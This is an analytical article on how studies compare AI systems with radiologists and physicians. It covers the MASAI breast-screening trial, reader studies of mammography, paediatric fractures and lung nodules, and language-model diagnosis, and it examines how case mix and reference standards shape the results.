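Researchers can also check breast screening judgements against later diagnoses. An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. If a reader misses fewer dangerous tumours, fewer interval cancers should follow.

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported breast cancer screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, and the system marked suspicious areas for them (Lund University, *AI support breast cancer screening*). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final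 results.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

About 82 women screened with AI support had interval cancers, compared with about 93 in the other group. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports this as a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI-supported method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. They could, so they showed that the method is not much worse by this measure, but not that it is better.

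The gain in sensitivity is statistically clearer (p = 0.031), but it doesn't necessarily mean an equal benefit to patients. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. This matches the 29% increase in detection from an earlier analysis. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) also reports that increase.

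Screening with AI therefore found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, or about 0.6 fewer at the most favourable end of the confidence interval. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would apparently not have been found within two years. Some may be dangerous tumours that radiologists would otherwise have found later, when they were harder to treat. Others may never have caused harm, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping anyone. Encouragingly, the AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), although the researchers report these figures only descriptively.

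MASAI compares radiologists who have AI with radiologists who don't, so it can't show that the AI system reads mammograms better than a radiologist. The system may detect tumours that radiologists overlook, or it may mainly flag the mammograms that need a longer look. But the trial does test how a hospital would use the system, and the AI-supported method reduced the number of readings by 44%. When these results came out, no other randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening had reported any, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

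### Who wins when AI and radiologists disagree?

Researchers can compare an AI system on its own with radiologists by counting who is right when they disagree. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports such counts for 17 radiologists in Singapore. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) covers children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic disease that makes bones brittle. The table also includes the lung study from *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, in which a specialist almost always sided with the original report.

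| Task | Who disagreed with the AI | Disagreements | AI right | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Consultants | 319 | 174 (55%) | Biopsy or two years of follow-up |
| Breast cancer | Senior residents | 380 | 238 (63%) | Biopsy or two years of follow-up |
| Breast cancer | Junior residents | 838 | 560 (67%) | Biopsy or two years of follow-up |
| Fractures in brittle bones | At least five of seven radiologists | 86 | 10 (12%) | Two specialists with extra information |
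| Lung nodules | Author of the original report | 546 | 2 at most | One specialist |

The AI systems are different products for different tasks, so some of this variation may reflect how good the systems are. But much of it could come from how the researchers chose the cases and the human comparison, and how they decided which answers were correct.

#### Breast cancer in Singapore

The Singapore study has the strongest reference standard of the three. Goh and colleagues used mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. A biopsy confirmed each cancer. The other women had either a biopsy that found no cancer or no cancer diagnosis within 24 months. Four consultants, four senior residents and nine junior residents each read all 500 mammograms.

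The AI system's wins over the consultants came almost entirely from the women with cancer:

| | AI right, consultant wrong | Consultant right, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Women with cancer** | 157 | 66 |
| **Women without cancer** | 17 | 79 |

Each row covers 1,000 readings, because four consultants each read 250 mammograms with cancer and 250 without. The AI system found 91 more cancers than the consultants did and raised 62 more false alarms. It was right in most of the disagreements overall because half of the women had cancer, whereas very few women in a screening programme do.

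Suppose a consultant and the AI system both read mammograms from 10,000 women, 70 of whom have cancer, and each has the same error rates as in the study for women with and without cancer. Among the women with cancer, the AI system would be right in about 11 disagreements and the consultant in 5. Among the women without cancer, the AI system would be right in about 169 and the consultant in 784. Overall, the AI system would be right in only 180 of 969 disagreements, or 19%, instead of 55%. It would still find about six more cancers than the consultant, but it would raise over 600 more false alarms.

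A higher threshold would reduce those false alarms, so the AUC is a fairer comparison. It was 0.93 for the AI system and 0.90 for the consultants. Goh and colleagues call this difference significant at one point, but they report a p-value of 0.21. The lead in disagreements could also be due to chance. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.10 for 174 wins against 145, and that is too low because the test treats the 319 disagreements as independent, although they concern only 145 women.

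The AI system's lead over residents is much larger, but the published figures are slightly inconsistent. The system read the same 500 mammograms in every comparison, so its accuracy should be the same each time. Adding its lead in disagreements to each group's reported accuracy gives the system an accuracy of about 84% in the comparison with consultants, 81% with senior residents and 82% with junior residents. These differences are too small to reverse the result for residents, but they are larger than its lead of about 1.5 percentage points over consultants.

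The dataset could favour either side. It left out earlier mammograms and medical histories, which radiologists can normally use, and the consultants found only 68.5% of the cancers. Yet 248 of the 250 cancers were rated suspicious or worse. The study also included a cancer only if a biopsy confirmed it within three months of the mammogram, which excluded tumours that radiologists overlooked for longer. An AI system would have its best chance of outperforming radiologists on those tumours.

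#### Fractures in children with brittle bones

Pauling and colleagues tested a commercial AI system on 336 X-ray images from 48 children. They counted 86 disagreements in which at least five of the seven radiologists opposed the AI system, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. Because this count leaves out disagreements involving fewer radiologists, it exaggerates how well a single radiologist would do against the system. On average, individual radiologists were right on 84.6% of the images, and the AI system was right on 82.1%.

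The gap was wider for whole examinations, which usually include several images. The radiologists averaged 83.4% on these, and the AI system scored 74.8%. An examination counts as positive if the reader marks a fracture on any of its images, so occasional false alarms add up. The AI system wrongly marked a fracture in 18 of the 42 examinations that had none.

Brittle bones are also an unusually hard test for this system, because they can look strange after repeated fractures and healing, and the developers had not trained it specifically on the disease. In an earlier study of other children, the system had a sensitivity of 93.6% and a specificity of 84.6%. In this study, they were 86.2% and 57.1% for whole examinations. Pauling and colleagues attribute the drop to the disease. They are probably right, although they had no comparison group of children with healthy bones.

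Two experienced children's radiologists set the correct answers. They could see the reason for the examination and any earlier images, which the seven readers and the AI system could not. This makes the standard somewhat independent of the readers' judgement, but the specialists and readers still shared a profession and its conventions. About four fifths of the 206 fractures were already healing. A healing fracture counted if its line was still visible, but not once the bone had fully reshaped itself. The researchers discussed the definitions of new and healing fractures with the readers beforehand, while the AI system had only what it had learned elsewhere. Some of its errors may therefore come from a different definition of a fracture.

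The less accurate AI system still helped the radiologists. When they reread the images with its answers, their accuracy on whole examinations rose to 90.7%, better than either alone. They mostly used it to withdraw false alarms. Because they all read the images without AI first, practice may explain part of the gain. They also found a slightly smaller share of the individual fractures with AI (77.1%) than without it (79.9%).

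Researchers can also choose disagreements in a way that favours the AI system. Sung, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application*, tested a system that detects neck fractures on CT scans from 328 patients. Two radiologists disagreed on 25 of these, and a third, who did not see the AI system's answers, cast the deciding vote. The first radiologist was right on 12, the second on 13 and the AI system on 15.

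On the 25 scans where the two radiologists disagreed, the vote made one of them right each time, so their scores had to add up to 25. Flipping a coin would get at least 15 right about a fifth of the time. On the other 303 scans, the radiologists agreed and were therefore counted as right, and the AI system differed from them on 19. Its overall accuracy was 91.2%, compared with about 96% for each radiologist. The first comparison was unfair to the radiologists, but this one is unfair to the AI system because the radiologists' own answers set the standard. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the system, but the bigger problem is that neither comparison independently tests who reads scans better.

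#### Lung nodules

The specialist in the lung study was one of the researchers and saw both the original report and the AI system's output before deciding, so he knew which answer came from a colleague. The researchers did not check his decisions against biopsies, follow-up scans or a second adjudicator's judgement.

The cases also favoured the radiologists. The 18 chest radiologists who wrote the original reports could see the AI system's findings while they worked. If the system detected a nodule that a radiologist had overlooked, and the radiologist added it to the report, the system's success was counted as an agreement. The remaining disagreements were mostly findings that a specialist had already had the chance to consider and reject.

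It is also somewhat unclear how serious the disagreements were. The researchers classed 340 of them as involving nodules that could affect a patient's care, generally defined as solid or partly solid nodules of at least 6 mm, but their examples include nodules of 4 mm and 2 mm. The AI system may well have performed badly at this hospital, given the disagreement on 84% of scans, but the near-perfect score for the original reports is weak evidence of how often they were right.

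In the mammography example, changing only the mix of cases lowers AI's share of wins from 55% to 19%, so the Singapore and brittle-bone results don't have to conflict. Radiologists had already screened the AI system's findings before anyone counted the disagreements in the lung study, which may be enough to explain its result.

### Language models and physicians

Language models have achieved some of their largest leads over physicians on written cases with known diagnoses. In 2025, Microsoft researchers tested an AI system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system received a short description of the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests one step at a time. Its most accurate version diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly, while 21 practising physicians averaged about 20%.

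The physicians could not use search engines or other outside help, and they were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. Journals also choose these cases because they are unusual, so a score of 20% on them is weak evidence of how often a physician is right about an ordinary patient. The test supports only the narrower conclusion that the system can recognise rare diseases far better than a generalist can from memory.

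Written cases also leave out part of the work of diagnosis, because someone who already knew the answer chose which facts to record. Every patient in them had a condition worth publishing, whereas many patients in a clinic have a minor illness or none. A system that readily suggests rare diseases could do very well on journal cases but send healthy people for needless tests, much as the breast-cancer system's false alarms would multiply in a screening programme.

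Peter Brodeur and colleagues came closer to ordinary practice by using the records of just under 80 real patients from an emergency department in Boston. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one for about two thirds of them, based on the notes made when they arrived. Two experienced physicians did so for about half. Other physicians scored the answers without knowing which came from the model.

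The patients were real, but the two physicians never met them. They worked from the same notes as the model, so they could not ask another question or notice that someone was struggling to breathe. This may have favoured the model, since language models normally work from text and emergency physicians only partly do. With so few patients, part of the model's lead over the better physician could also be luck.
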